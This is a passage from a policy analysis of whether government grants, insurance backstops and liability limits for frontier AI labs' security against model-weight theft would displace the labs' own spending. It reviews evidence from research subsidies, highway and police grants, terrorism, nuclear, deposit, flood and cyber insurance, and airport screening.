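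The form of payment seems to matter even among defense contractors. *Effects of Government R&D on Private R&D Investment and Productivity* reports that each dollar of research the government bought under contract led companies to spend about 27 cents more of their own. When the government instead reimbursed contractors for research as overhead, they apparently spent less. A contract pays for new work the government has specified, while reimbursement covers work the company chose itself and might have done anyway. Several frontier labs sell to the US government. If it let them charge their ordinary security costs to federal contracts, it would be using the form of payment that did worse in this comparison.

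Reviews of company research subsidies have become somewhat more favorable over time. Toole (1999) and his co-authors surveyed 35 years of studies and called the findings ambivalent, partly because few studies were clear about what experiment they were approximating. Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 studies published since 2000. After adjusting for publication bias, they rejected crowding out but found no substantial additionality, which in this literature often means that companies add their own money to the subsidy. On that reading, the typical recipient neither cuts its own budget nor raises it much, and a dollar of subsidy adds about a dollar of research.

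Aristei, Sterlacchini and Venturini found the same pattern among manufacturers in the largest European Union countries between 2007 and 2009. Companies that received grants neither cut their own research spending nor increased it. Many companies had trouble borrowing during the financial crisis of those years, so the study is weaker evidence about companies with plenty of cash.

Recipients' responses can also differ greatly from the average. Isabel Busom's 2000 study of Spanish companies found full crowding out at about 30 percent of them. Other researchers found that crowding out was most likely when the subsidy was very small or very large compared with the recipient's own research spending. A program that funds only a few labs cannot rely on the average, because much of the budget could go to one lab that cuts its own spending by the full amount of its grant.

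### Highway grants

Early studies of government grants found that spending on the funded purpose usually rose by far more than theory predicted, often by the full amount of the grant. The economist Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect, because money sticks where it hits. In theory, a state that already spends more on roads than a highway grant requires should treat the grant like any other income and move much of its own road money to schools or a tax cut.

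In *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (2002), Knight suspected that these studies had mistaken cases like the Big Dig for the flypaper effect. If voters in a state want more roads, their representatives will fight harder for highway money, and the state will also spend more of its own. To find differences in grants that did not reflect what voters wanted, Knight looked at each state's power in Congress, measured by its seats on the transportation committees, its share of members in the majority party and their average time in office. In a simple comparison, highway spending rose by more than a dollar for each dollar of grants. When Knight used only the differences in grants that political power could explain, spending rose by 12 cents, which means states cut their own spending by 88 cents. The estimate was imprecise, and the data were consistent with an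 increase as large as 94 cents.

*Federal-Aid Highways* (2004), a report by Congress's auditing arm, the Government Accountability Office, estimated that states cut their own highway spending by about 50 cents for each extra federal dollar. It also found that the cut grew from 18 cents in the mid-1980s to nearly 60 cents in the 1990s, but this rise is uncertain because the plausible ranges were wide. The range for the earlier period ran from a 21-cent increase in state spending to a 57-cent cut, and the range for the 1990s ran from a 21-cent cut to a 97-cent cut.

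Leduc and Wilson (2022), in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, overturned Knight's result. They first reproduced it with his data, then added a separate adjustment for each year to remove the effects of events, such as recessions, that affect every state at once. With this adjustment, highway spending rose by 53 cents per grant dollar instead of almost nothing. When they extended the data from 1997 to 2018, the figure rose to $1.56.

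Knight's measures of political power were also poor predictors of how much money a state received. Leduc and Wilson replaced them with the amounts that federal formulas assign to each state. These formulas use three-year-old data, such as the length of a state's interstate highways, so the amounts do not depend on what the state wants to spend this year. They found that spending rose by $1.17 per grant dollar in the same year and by about $1.30 over six years.

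The table compares these estimates with two others that GAO reviewed, by the economists Harry Meyers and Shama Gamkhar.

| Study | Years covered | State money withdrawn per extra federal dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Meyers | 1976–1982 | None |
| Gamkhar | 1976–1990 | 22 or 63 cents, depending on the stage at which grants are counted |
| Knight | 1983–1997 | 88 cents |
| Leduc and Wilson, with yearly adjustments | 1983–1997 | 47 cents |
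| GAO | 1983–2000 | About 50 cents |
| Leduc and Wilson, with federal formulas | 1983–2018 | None; states added 17 cents |

The most recent estimate deserves the most weight because it uses the best method and data covering the longest period. But the best study available in 2003 suggested nearly full displacement, while the best available in 2022 suggested none, so a single good study of AI labs, if one existed, should not settle the question either.

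The answer also depends on what counts as displacement. Meyers found none when he looked only for money that states moved out of highways altogether. When he also counted money that states moved from roads eligible for federal aid to other roads, the rate was 63 percent. Someone evaluating a grant to a lab would face the same choice. If the grant pays to protect model weights and the lab moves its own money from weights to customer data, the lab still spends as much of its own money on security, but less of it on the government's priority.

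### Large grants with few conditions

Leduc and Wilson (2015), in *Are State Governments Roadblocks to Federal Stimulus?*, found that states added to their highway spending when they received grants from the 2009 economic stimulus. States had strong reasons to replace their own spending with the grants, since they were badly short of money and Congress had waived the usual rule that they pay 20 percent of a highway project. To isolate the effect of the grants, Leduc and Wilson used federal formulas and, as a second approach, a 1944 plan for the interstate system, which still predicts how much highway money each state receives. In 2010, the first full year, each stimulus dollar raised highway spending by about 80 cents. By 2012 the total increase had reached $2 to $3.

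They offer two explanations. Work on a federally funded road may make work on the roads around it more useful. Construction companies may also have pressed states to keep spending, since states whose politicians got a larger share of their donations from the public works industry spent more of their grants on highways. Security vendors might likewise support a lab's head of security in budget disputes with its finance director.

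Displacement may also take years to appear. Leduc and Wilson describe a 2004 study in which Nora Gordon used new census counts of poor children, which shifted federal aid among school districts without warning. School spending at first rose by about a dollar for each dollar of aid, but in the long run nearly all of the increase disappeared as other funding fell. An annual audit of a lab could therefore show success for the first year or two and miss later displacement. Highway spending instead grew over time, perhaps because roads take years to plan and build.

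### Police officers and the rule against replacing local money

The federal Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) program pays cities to hire police officers. Its rules forbid cities from using the money to replace their own spending, so it is one of the more useful comparisons for a security program that attaches conditions to its funding.

William Evans and Emily Owens (2007) followed 2,074 cities from 1990 to 2001. The program usually paid 75 percent of the cost of a new officer. Police forces grew by about 0.7 officers for each officer the government funded, so crowding out was about 30 percent despite the rule. The cities were not chosen at random, so the estimate could be wrong if grants went to cities that were already planning to hire.

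In 2009 the program had a much larger budget, and it paid the full entry-level salary and benefits of each new or rehired officer for three years. According to *Policing and Crime*, a conference paper, cities asked for $8 billion but the program had $1 billion. Officials scored the applications on crime and financial need and funded those with the highest scores. Steven Mello compared cities above and below the funding cutoff in *More COPS, less crime* (2019); the figures here come from his 2018 draft. Even near the cutoff, funded cities tended to be larger and have higher unemployment than unfunded ones, so Mello compared how each group changed after 2009 instead of relying on the cutoff alone.

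Police forces grew by about 3.2 percent more in cities above the line. Each $92,500 of federal money added one officer for one year, when an officer's annual pay averaged about $67,000. This implies roughly 70 percent of the officers the money could have paid for were additional, which is close to the earlier estimate. Emily Weisburst's study of the same program, which Mello cites, found an increase of 0.65 officers for each one funded.

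The evidence from police budgets is less favorable. Mello found no measurable rise in police spending per resident among the cities for which he had budget data. *Policing and Crime* used the cut-off directly and found a short-term increase of 0.8 percent. The average grant was worth about $10 per resident each year, and local governments nationwide spent somewhat under $300 per resident on police, so a grant that displaced no local spending should have raised the total by more than 3 percent. The comparison is rough because the budget data were incomplete and cities may not have hired everyone at once.

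One possible explanation is that cities hired the officers they had promised and saved on something else, such as overtime or equipment. A funder can count officers more easily than it can trace money left out of next year's equipment budget. A lab could likewise hire the twenty security engineers a grant requires and put off replacing old hardware. None of these studies compares cities that had to follow the rule with cities that did not, so they cannot show how much displacement the rule prevented.

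### Matching grants that stop matching

Requiring recipients to pay part of the cost may not prevent displacement if they already pay much more than the required share. Federal highway grants required states to pay at least 20 percent of the cost of most projects, but GAO found that in 2000 states were already paying about 49 percent of the total for eligible roads. They could take a larger federal grant, cut their own spending and still meet the requirement. GAO said the program was to some extent functioning as a general cash transfer.

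Whether the government matches the recipient's next dollar matters more. An earlier GAO review of some 30 years of research on federal grants found that states withdrew, on average, about 60 cents of their own money for each extra federal dollar, with estimates for different programs ranging from 11 to 74 cents. Programs that matched state spending without limit, such as Medicaid, generally led states to spend more, with a middle estimate of 38 cents of extra state money per federal dollar. Programs with a capped match or no match displaced more state spending. Once a state reaches the cap, spending another dollar of its own brings in no federal money.

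This matters for the 50 percent match in the earlier worked example, which raised a lab's total security spending from $230 million to $300 million at a public cost of $150 million. If the government will contribute no more than $100 million, the match runs out when total spending reaches $200 million. The lab would pay full price for anything beyond that, so it stops at $230 million. It would have spent the same total with no program, so the $100 million of public money adds nothing to security spending.

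GAO suggested that the government could match only the amount a recipient spends above its spending in some earlier period. In the same example, the government would pay half of each dollar above $230 million. Total spending would again reach $300 million, but the public would pay $35 million instead of $150 million. A lab that expected such a program could hold down its security budget beforehand to lower its baseline, so the government should set the baseline using years before anyone proposed the program.

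Tax credits for research work somewhat like matching grants, since a company that spends more gets more. Economists have studied them extensively, but few have compared them directly with grants, and the evidence does not settle which works better. Many AI companies have made large losses, so a security credit that they could use only against their tax bills would be worth little to them until they made a profit.

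### Spending floors for growing companies

Based on its earlier reviews, GAO advised that the spending floor in a maintenance-of-effort rule should be an amount auditors can measure objectively, rise with inflation, and start from a typical year. A floor based on an unusually expensive year would lock the recipient into high spending, so GAO suggested waivers for recipients that could prove this had happened. Leduc and Wilson note that such rules are hard to enforce even in normal times and harder in a recession, when states may have to cut spending in every area.

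A frontier lab poses nearly the opposite problem. Suppose a lab spends $200 million on security this year and had planned to spend $400 million next year because the company is doubling in size. The government gives it $150 million on condition that its own spending stay at or above $200 million. The lab then spends $250 million of its own money, which meets the condition, but the whole grant has replaced money it had already planned to spend. Adjusting the $200 million minimum for inflation would barely help.

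The spending floor has to grow with the company. GAO proposed measuring a state's highway spending against the amount it could raise in taxes, though it did so for a different option, a formula that rewards states for their effort. The equivalent for a lab would be security spending as a share of revenue or of spending on computing power. Under that rule, the lab above could not have cut its planned budget from $400 million to $250 million while it doubled in size. A fixed share could require more spending than a lab needs, since security does not necessarily get twice as expensive when a lab buys twice as many chips. A lab might also find it easier to relabel ordinary engineering as security than to meet a rising target.

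GAO also mentions grants that reward results, such as federal road safety payments to states where more people wear seat belts. The government could similarly pay labs based on how well they withstand its test attacks, and a lab could not earn those payments by relabeling existing spending.

### Where frontier labs fit

If a lab was about to buy protection anyway, a cash grant for it would probably displace most of the lab's own spending on it. Frontier labs can raise money more easily than almost any company in these studies, and they most closely resemble Wallsten's publicly traded firms. Howell's favorable results come mainly from companies that investors were not yet willing to fund.

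Leduc and Wilson found that states with large savings spent more of their highway grants on highways than states with small savings did, perhaps because they had fewer other bills to pay. This suggests that plentiful money leads to less displacement, while Howell's results suggest the opposite. The two findings are consistent if displacement depends on how badly the recipient wants to spend the money on something else. A startup with an untested idea wants to spend its grant on that idea, while a state in a budget crisis wants to spend it on salaries. A frontier lab has plenty of money but also an almost unlimited use for more computing power, so in this respect it may behave more like the state in crisis.

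The two settings also differ in how much the public gains from displaced money. GAO acknowledged that a state that moves highway money to schools or health care may be making a sensible choice for its residents, but that reasoning does not apply to a lab that moves security money to computing power.

A government contract to build SL5 measures resembles the defense research that drew in private money only if no lab was already planning to buy those measures. Officials who want quick, visible results will be tempted to fund measures that labs have already designed and priced, which is the problem that *Regulation* describes. A simple safeguard is to ask each lab for its security plans and budgets before announcing what the program will cover, and to leave out anything already in them.

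Grants for the security of ports, nonprofits, and state and local computer systems are more like payments for AI lab security than road or research grants are, and the same methods could measure how much of the recipients' own spending they displace. If officials score applicants and keep the scores of those they reject, a researcher can compare the security budgets of funded and rejected applicants a few years later. There are too few frontier labs for this, but a security program might also include their suppliers, such as data center operators and chip designers. There could be enough suppliers for researchers to use a lottery or a score cut-off to find out, before most of the budget was spent, whether the grants were replacing private money.

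## Field studies of insurance and government guarantees

Grants pay for protection in advance, while a backstop pays only after a loss. In the earlier worked example, a free backstop for half of the lab's loss doubled the lab's yearly chance of a breach. Governments have backstopped losses from terrorism, nuclear accidents, bank failures and floods for decades, so economists can check whether people and companies take less care as a result. Banks with insured depositors did take more risk. Evidence from the other programs is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

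None of these governments promises to pay every loss in full. Each program sets the order in which parties pay, and the larger the insured party's own share of the loss, the more reason it still has to be careful.

| Program | Who pays first | Who pays next | Where the promise ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism insurance | The insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums on covered lines | The government (80%) and the insurer (20%) | $100 billion of insured losses a year |
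| Pool Re (Britain) | The insurer, up to a fixed amount | Pool Re's own fund, then a Treasury loan | No limit on the loan |
| US nuclear liability | The plant's private insurance, up to $500 million | All reactor operators, up to about $160 million per reactor | About $16 billion |
| US deposit insurance | The bank's shareholders | A fund that banks pay into | $250,000 per depositor at each bank |
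| US flood insurance | The household, up to its deductible | A federal program | $250,000 for a house |

### Terrorism insurance

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $45 billion. As a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) recounts, insurers then realized that they lacked the data to model or price terrorism, and many raised premiums sharply or stopped covering it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism coverage and has the government share the losses.

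*The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Congressional Research Service) explains how insurers and the government split terrorism losses. The Treasury Secretary must first certify an attack that caused more than $5 million in losses. Certified losses across the industry must then pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer pays its deductible, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest. Neither the insurers nor the government owe anything for total losses above $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in covered premiums and $700 million in claims would pay a $200 million deductible and $100 million of the remaining $500 million, and the government would pay the other $400 million. In congressional testimony with the same title, Sartain (2025) said deductibles range from under $1 million for small insurers to over $1 billion for the largest.

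The government charges nothing in advance for this promise. But if the industry's losses stay below a set level ($42.7 billion in 2022), the government must later use surcharges on policies to collect 140 percent of what it paid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. In the example, that comes to $560 million. Businesses with covered policies pay the surcharge no matter how well they guarded their own buildings.

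Similar terms would weaken security at the lab in the worked example. If the lab paid the first $1 billion of its $5 billion loss and 20 percent of the rest, or $1.8 billion in all, it would spend about $128 million a year on security instead of $230 million, and its yearly chance of a breach would rise from 2 to 5.6 percent. If the lab alone also had to repay 140 percent of the government's share, a breach would cost it $6.3 billion, and it would spend $253 million, more than it would with no backstop. If all five labs in the industry split the repayment equally, a breach would cost the lab $2.7 billion, and it would spend $168 million, restoring only about two-fifths of the lost spending.

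Congress has made insurers bear somewhat more of the losses over time. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a 2015 law gradually cut the government's share from 85 to 80 percent and doubled the industry threshold to $200 million. The program had lapsed for 12 days before the president signed that law. According to the Office of Senator Crapo in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically, and businesses lost their cover without notice. After twelve years of public support, many private insurers were still unwilling to carry the risk alone. In *Insuring Against Terrorism*, Smetters (2005) thinks private markets could insure even very large terrorism losses if the government changed the tax and accounting rules that make it expensive for insurers to hold reserves.

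The program now expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034 and to double the $5 million certification threshold starting in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed a different version on September 28. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reported that the two chambers still had to agree on one text.

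It is hard to tell whether the program has made building owners less careful. The Treasury has never certified an attack, so there are no claims to compare. The backstop also affects owners only through the price of their insurance. Some policies include terrorism cover at no additional charge, and the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) tracks these separately. An owner with such a policy saves nothing on terrorism cover by hiring guards, but that would also be true without the federal program if the insurer still charged nothing extra.

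British insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual company that insures insurers, in 1993 after IRA bombing in the City of London had made private cover scarce. Pool Re pays the Treasury for its guarantee and would have to repay any loan made under it from later premiums. It has covered several large bombings, including one in Manchester in 1996, without borrowing. Its rates have depended heavily on location and have been highest in central London. This gives a business more reason to move away than to improve its security, although Pool Re has offered small discounts for approved protective measures.

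### When one target's guards endanger another

In *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002; final version 2005) suggest that governments back terrorism insurance more generously than hurricane insurance partly because they may want businesses to protect themselves less. In their model, terrorists divide their effort among several targets, and guarding one target shifts some of that effort to the others. With four identical targets and a fixed total effort, each of the other three receives a third of the effort that the guarded target repels.

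Better protection also makes terrorism less rewarding, so terrorists may shift some effort into peaceful activities such as propaganda. But if they can see which targets have guards, the danger to the other targets still rises. Subsidized insurance reduces this danger by making targets less eager to protect themselves. Businesses that leave a city center for safety can also damage national morale, and cheap insurance may persuade them to stay.

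If attackers cannot see which targets are protected, guarding one target does not divert them to others. Hidden protection helps every target if a lower chance of success leads attackers to attack less, and in that case Lakdawalla and Zanjani would tax insurance to encourage protection. Extremists who see no value in peaceful methods would not attack less, so it would help only the target that bought it.

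Labs keep much of their security secret, but a capable intelligence service can learn some of it by probing. More importantly, the model's targets bear or insure their own losses, whereas a state's theft of weights harms outsiders whichever lab lost them, so the public gains nothing if every lab lowers its guard. This difference also reverses another of the paper's results. If terrorists always hit the weakest target, every target has a reason to be slightly better protected than its neighbors, and spending escalates. Lakdawalla and Zanjani treat this as an expensive arms race that only free and complete insurance can end, but the public might welcome such a race among AI labs.

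### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the operators of American nuclear plants owe the public after an accident. The plant's private insurance pays the first $500 million. If the damage is greater, every reactor operator in the country contributes. Once these contributions run out, at roughly $16 billion in total, the operators owe nothing more and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

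The limit effectively subsidizes operators by sparing them the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated this subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. They used the prices insurers charged for existing cover to infer how likely accidents of different sizes were, then extrapolated to losses above the limit. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000.

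These estimates differ by a factor of more than 30 because accidents above the limit are so rare that analysts have to guess the shape of the curve. A backstop for stolen weights would be even harder to value, because there are hardly any insurance prices for that risk to extrapolate from.

The size of the subsidy also does not show whether operators run their plants less carefully. Even with a subsidy, they have reason to be careful, because a serious accident can destroy the plant. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only about three months. By contrast, a lab whose weights are stolen still has its model and can keep selling access to it.

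Regulation puts much of the pressure on nuclear plant operators that unlimited liability might otherwise provide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants, stations inspectors at them and can order them to shut down. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades its members' plants. Operators have good reason to watch one another because they share the bill for any large accident and expect stricter rules after it.

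Catherine Hausman's 2014 study gives some evidence that this oversight works. She examined plants that regulated utilities had sold to companies selling power at market prices. The new owners earned more from each extra day of operation, which might have tempted them to neglect safety. Hausman found no decline in safety, and some measures improved. All these plants had the same liability limit, so her study cannot isolate the limit's effect on safety.

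Inspection has also nearly failed to prevent a serious accident. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff suspected cracks in the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and wanted it shut for inspection by the end of the year. The commission let the owner keep running it until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay. A government that relied on a lab's models for defense work might also be slow to order the lab to stop.

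### Bank deposits

Deposit insurance provides the clearest evidence of moral hazard. People who could lose their savings have a reason to watch their bank and move their money if the bank looks unsafe. Once the government insures their deposits, they can stop watching, and the bank can take more risk without losing deposits or paying higher interest.

In 2002, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache tested whether deposit insurance makes banking crises more likely, using data from 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. Countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a crisis. The effect was larger where the cover was more generous, where the government ran the scheme and where legal and regulatory institutions were weak. They tried to account for the possibility that countries adopt insurance because their banks are already fragile, but comparisons between countries cannot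 fully rule this out.

Comparing neighboring banks avoids much of the problem. Between 1908 and 1917, eight American states introduced deposit insurance for state-chartered banks. Nationally chartered banks in the same towns could not join. Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski found in 2019 that the insured banks drew deposits away from their uninsured neighbors and made more loans while holding less capital and cash. Depositors kept punishing uninsured banks for signs of weakness but stopped punishing insured ones. All eight state systems collapsed after farm prices fell in the 1920s.

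Deposit insurance can also help by stopping a panic. Deniz Anginer and colleagues found that banks with generous insurance were riskier before the 2008 financial crisis but safer during it. Overall, the harm in normal years outweighed the benefit in the crisis. A guarantee for AI labs would have no comparable benefit, because customers' fear of a theft does not make one more likely.

Labs also face less outside pressure to be careful than banks did before deposit insurance, so there is less for a guarantee to weaken. A lab's customers probably worry more about their own data than about the model weights, and outsiders learn little about how well the lab protects either. The shift of deposits to insured banks is a more relevant warning, because a federal guarantee might help a lab win customers and investors from a more careful rival that had none.

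### Floods and disaster aid

In a 2018 paper, Carolyn Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky studied whether disaster aid leads American households to buy less flood insurance. Floods can make people more aware of the danger, so they used statistical methods to separate the effect of the aid from that of the flood. They found that federal grants to households lowered average coverage by roughly $4,000 to $5,000 the following year, which is small for a program that insures a house for up to $250,000.

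The share of households with insurance did not fall, probably because many people who accept federal disaster aid must buy flood insurance afterward. This requirement did not stop them from choosing less cover. The police grants had a similar result. Cities hired officers, but their total police budgets rose by less than the grants.

Using surveys of people at risk from floods in Germany and hurricanes in the United States, Paul Hudson and colleagues (2017) found no sign that insured households took fewer precautions than uninsured ones. A likely explanation is that cautious people both buy insurance and prepare their homes. Insurance might still lead these people to take fewer precautions than they would without it, but comparing them with less cautious, uninsured households would not reveal this.

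Disaster aid and insurance reach different people. People who buy flood insurance have shown some concern about floods, while people receive aid because they were flooded, whether or not they had worried about it before. If a government sold guarantees to labs, the buyers might be mostly careful companies. A free guarantee would also cover labs that had never thought much about theft.

### Cyber insurance

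Cyber insurance comes closest, among existing kinds of insurance, to covering the theft of a model. It pays for losses from hacking and usually for part of the cost of responding. When a hacker took data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank had $400 million of cover with a $10 million deductible.

*Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* models a firm that spends money to prevent a breach and, if one occurs, to limit the damage. In most cases, insurance lowers spending on prevention but raises spending on clean-up. Suppose a policy refunds 80 percent of the clean-up bill and 80 percent of half the losses, with the other half, including harms such as damage to reputation, left uninsured. A dollar of clean-up then costs the firm 20 cents, and each dollar of loss avoided saves it 60 cents. The firm therefore keeps spending until another dollar of clean-up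 avoids only about 33 cents of losses, whereas without insurance it would stop once another dollar avoided less than a dollar of losses.

Customers benefit from a strong response when, for example, a bank quickly replaces stolen card numbers. A lab cannot replace stolen weights this way, so society would suffer from the drop in prevention and gain little from the better response.

Attackers may also take advantage of insurance. *To insure or not to insure* (Li and Liao, 2025) models a firm that buys cover once attacks become likely enough, and then spends less on its own security. The attacker does best by posing just enough of a threat to make the firm buy insurance, because a greater threat would make it strengthen its defenses again. This model fits ransomware gangs, which profit when an insurer pays the ransom, much better than it fits spies, who gain nothing from a payout and would prefer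 that the lab never noticed them.

Insurers may have little reason to correct the problem. Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017), in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, assume that more attackers join in when targets are less secure. In their model, even fairly priced insurance lowers total security spending and attracts more attackers. A monopoly insurer can profit by requiring too little security, because it can charge more when the danger is greater. These results are a reason not to leave security standards entirely to insurers. They are not a forecast of what labs would do, because the model excludes targeted attacks by advanced groups, which Massacci and colleagues leave to national security agencies.

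Studies of actual insurance are not much more encouraging. Li and Liao reviewed earlier research and found little empirical evidence that insurance motivates firms to invest in security. They also report that policyholders tend not to use the prevention services insurers offer, except when recovering from a breach. In a 2019 study, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined policies and pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Prices depended heavily on a company's size, and some insurers charged flat rates regardless of a company's security.

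After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, many insurers began to require basic security measures, such as two-factor authentication and backups that an intruder cannot reach. This probably improved security at some firms, but it also makes insured firms harder to compare with uninsured ones, since a firm may now lack insurance because its security is too poor for any insurer to accept.

The United States has no separate federal backstop for cyber losses, though the federal terrorism insurance program can cover some cyberattacks. In 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on changing that program's deductibles, federal share or covered lines of insurance to encourage insurance against cyberterrorism, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury's Annual Checkup on Terrorism Risk Insurance*. The Treasury's June 2026 report models three cyber disasters, two involving ransomware and one involving the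 mass cancellation of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. None involves a stolen AI model, and the program would probably not cover a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service, because the law covers acts meant to coerce the public or the government.

### Deductibles, premiums and inspection

Deductibles make drivers more careful. Drivers usually choose their own insurance, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a policy from the kind of driver who buys it. Sarit Weisburd avoided this problem in a 2015 study of Israeli workers, some of whom had insurance through their employers. She estimated that each $100 reduction in what a driver would pay for an accident raised the chance of an accident by about 1.7 percentage points.

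A deductible must be large relative to the loss to keep a lab careful. Capital One's $10 million deductible would matter little to a frontier lab. Weight theft is also an all-or-nothing loss, so if insurance covers everything above the deductible, the lab acts as though the deductible were the whole loss. In the worked example, an uninsured lab would spend $230 million on security. A $4 billion deductible would reduce that to $208 million, and a $1 billion deductible would reduce it to $69 million. A deductible large enough to preserve the lab's caution therefore leaves it with most of the risk the insurance was supposed to remove.

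Political pressure can make risk-based premiums too low to discourage risk-taking, even though in theory they avoid this conflict, as the worked example showed. The United States has had risk-based premiums for deposit insurance since 1993. But Congress barred the insurer from charging well-rated banks while its fund was above a target, and from 1996 to 2006 more than nine in ten banks paid nothing. A bank could take somewhat more risk and still pay nothing, as long as it kept its good rating.

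If the government helps labs buy insurance, it also matters whether it contributes a fixed amount or a percentage of the price, a distinction drawn by Lakdawalla and Zanjani. Suppose better security earns a lab a $10 million discount on its premium. If the government pays half of every premium, the lab keeps only $5 million of the discount. If the government instead contributes a fixed $20 million, the lab keeps all of it. The advice is reversed for subsidizing security spending itself, where a percentage match gives the lab more reason to spend than a fixed grant does.

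In 1983 the regulator of American savings and loan associations moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not move with it. The office then examined the region's associations less often until it had rebuilt its staff. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that these associations took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, especially in real estate, and that more of them failed. Their deposits were federally insured both before and after the move, so the drop in examinations is a more likely cause than the insurance.

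This evidence is stronger than the evidence for charging labs risk-based premiums. An inspector can also find an unguarded server without knowing what a theft would cost, which an insurer needs to know to set a fair price. Inspection still depends on skilled staff and a willingness to act on what they find, as the unfilled jobs in Dallas and the delay at Davis-Besse showed.

### Harm that nobody claims

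Even a perfectly priced insurance policy would correct only for losses that someone can claim, so the lab in the worked example would still spend only half of what would be best for society. To close the gap, the government could also charge the lab for the expected harm to outsiders. With $45 billion of outside harm, the charge would be $900 million a year at a 2 percent chance of theft and $90 million at 0.2 percent. This would in effect be a tax on weak security, and its rate would depend on the amount of outside harm, which nobody can estimate with confidence.

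People harmed by a stolen model could in principle sue the lab, since a foreign intelligence service is beyond the courts' jurisdiction. Lakdawalla and Talley (2005) study lawsuits of this kind in *Optimal Liability for Terrorism*. They conclude that the best rules would often require unlikely defendants to pay unlikely plaintiffs, and that existing liability law would struggle to produce such rules. Those suing an AI lab would also have to show that a weapon or cyberattack, perhaps years later, depended on weights taken from that lab, which might not know that anyone had copied them.

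Losses to outsiders and losses to the lab itself therefore call for different treatment. A lab that expects few successful lawsuits gains little from a government promise to compensate outsiders, so the promise would do little to weaken its security. If courts became more willing to hold labs responsible, the same promise would remove a larger incentive to prevent theft, and the government would need to charge for it or require inspections. A promise to cover the lab's own losses from a theft is already riskier, because most of what a lab stands to lose is contracts, customers and its technical lead.

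## Case histories: who paid and who was blamed when government took on private security

A lab that loses its weights to a spy can face legal liability, meaning that courts make it pay damages. Customers, legislators and reporters can also blame it, and it may lose contracts as a result even if nobody sues. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, people who handed an unfair decision to someone else escaped most of the punishment for it. American companies have sometimes escaped liability or public blame when the government paid for, took over or approved their security, but those that escaped one did not always escape the other.

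### Airport screening

From 1973, after a spate of hijackings, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to screen passengers and their carry-on bags. The airlines usually hired security companies to do this and paid little for it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000) found that screeners at one airport started at $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant in the same building started its staff at $7. Screener turnover at 19 large airports averaged more than 125 percent a year. Screeners missed 13 percent of test objects in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987, and in 1997 the FAA began to keep the results secret. The FAA could fine an airline whose screeners missed a standard test object, but the fines evidently did not give airlines enough reason to pay for better screeners.

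GAO also visited five countries where the government or the airport was responsible for screening. All five had lower screener turnover than the United States, and most paid screeners more. In a joint test with one of these countries, the foreign screeners found hidden objects more than twice as often as the Americans. GAO could not tell which differences in screening practices explained the result, so the comparison is only weak evidence against leaving screening to airlines.

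Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, *Public Law 107–42* (2001) capped each airline's liability for them at the amount of its liability insurance. It also set up a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. The fund's administrator had to disregard negligence, and applicants generally gave up the right to sue. Nearly all the bereaved families chose the fund. About a hundred sued instead, but their suits ended without a trial, so no jury decided whether the airlines had been negligent.

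This cap cannot have made airlines careless before the attacks, since nobody knew that Congress would pass it. For future attacks, another provision let the Secretary of Transportation limit an airline's liability to third parties, such as people on the ground, to $100 million, and the government would owe the rest. Congress first granted this power for 180 days but later extended it to December 2014, according to the text of the statute on OpenJurist. If a $100 million limit applied to the whole $5 billion loss in the earlier worked example, the lab would spend nothing on security. The airlines' limit was less dangerous because the Secretary would decide case by case, so an airline could not count on it, and because an attack would still destroy the airline's planes and scare off its customers.

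In November 2001 Congress gave airport screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Passengers paid a fee of $2.50 per boarding, up to $5 for a one-way trip. Airlines paid a second fee, which the D.C. Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, said was meant to cover the gap between the cost of the service and what passengers paid. Congress capped the airlines' total fee at what they had paid to screen passengers and property in 2000.

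The cap worked like a maintenance-of-effort rule, because the airlines were to keep paying roughly what they had paid before. It also gave them a reason to understate what they had spent on security in 2000.

| Estimate of yearly cost | Who made it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $1 billion | Airlines' trade association, August 2001 | All airline security |
| $750 million | TSA, early 2002 | Screening passengers and property |
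| $319 million | The airlines, in reports to TSA | Screening passengers and property |
| $448 million | GAO, 2005 | Screening, including people who were not flying |
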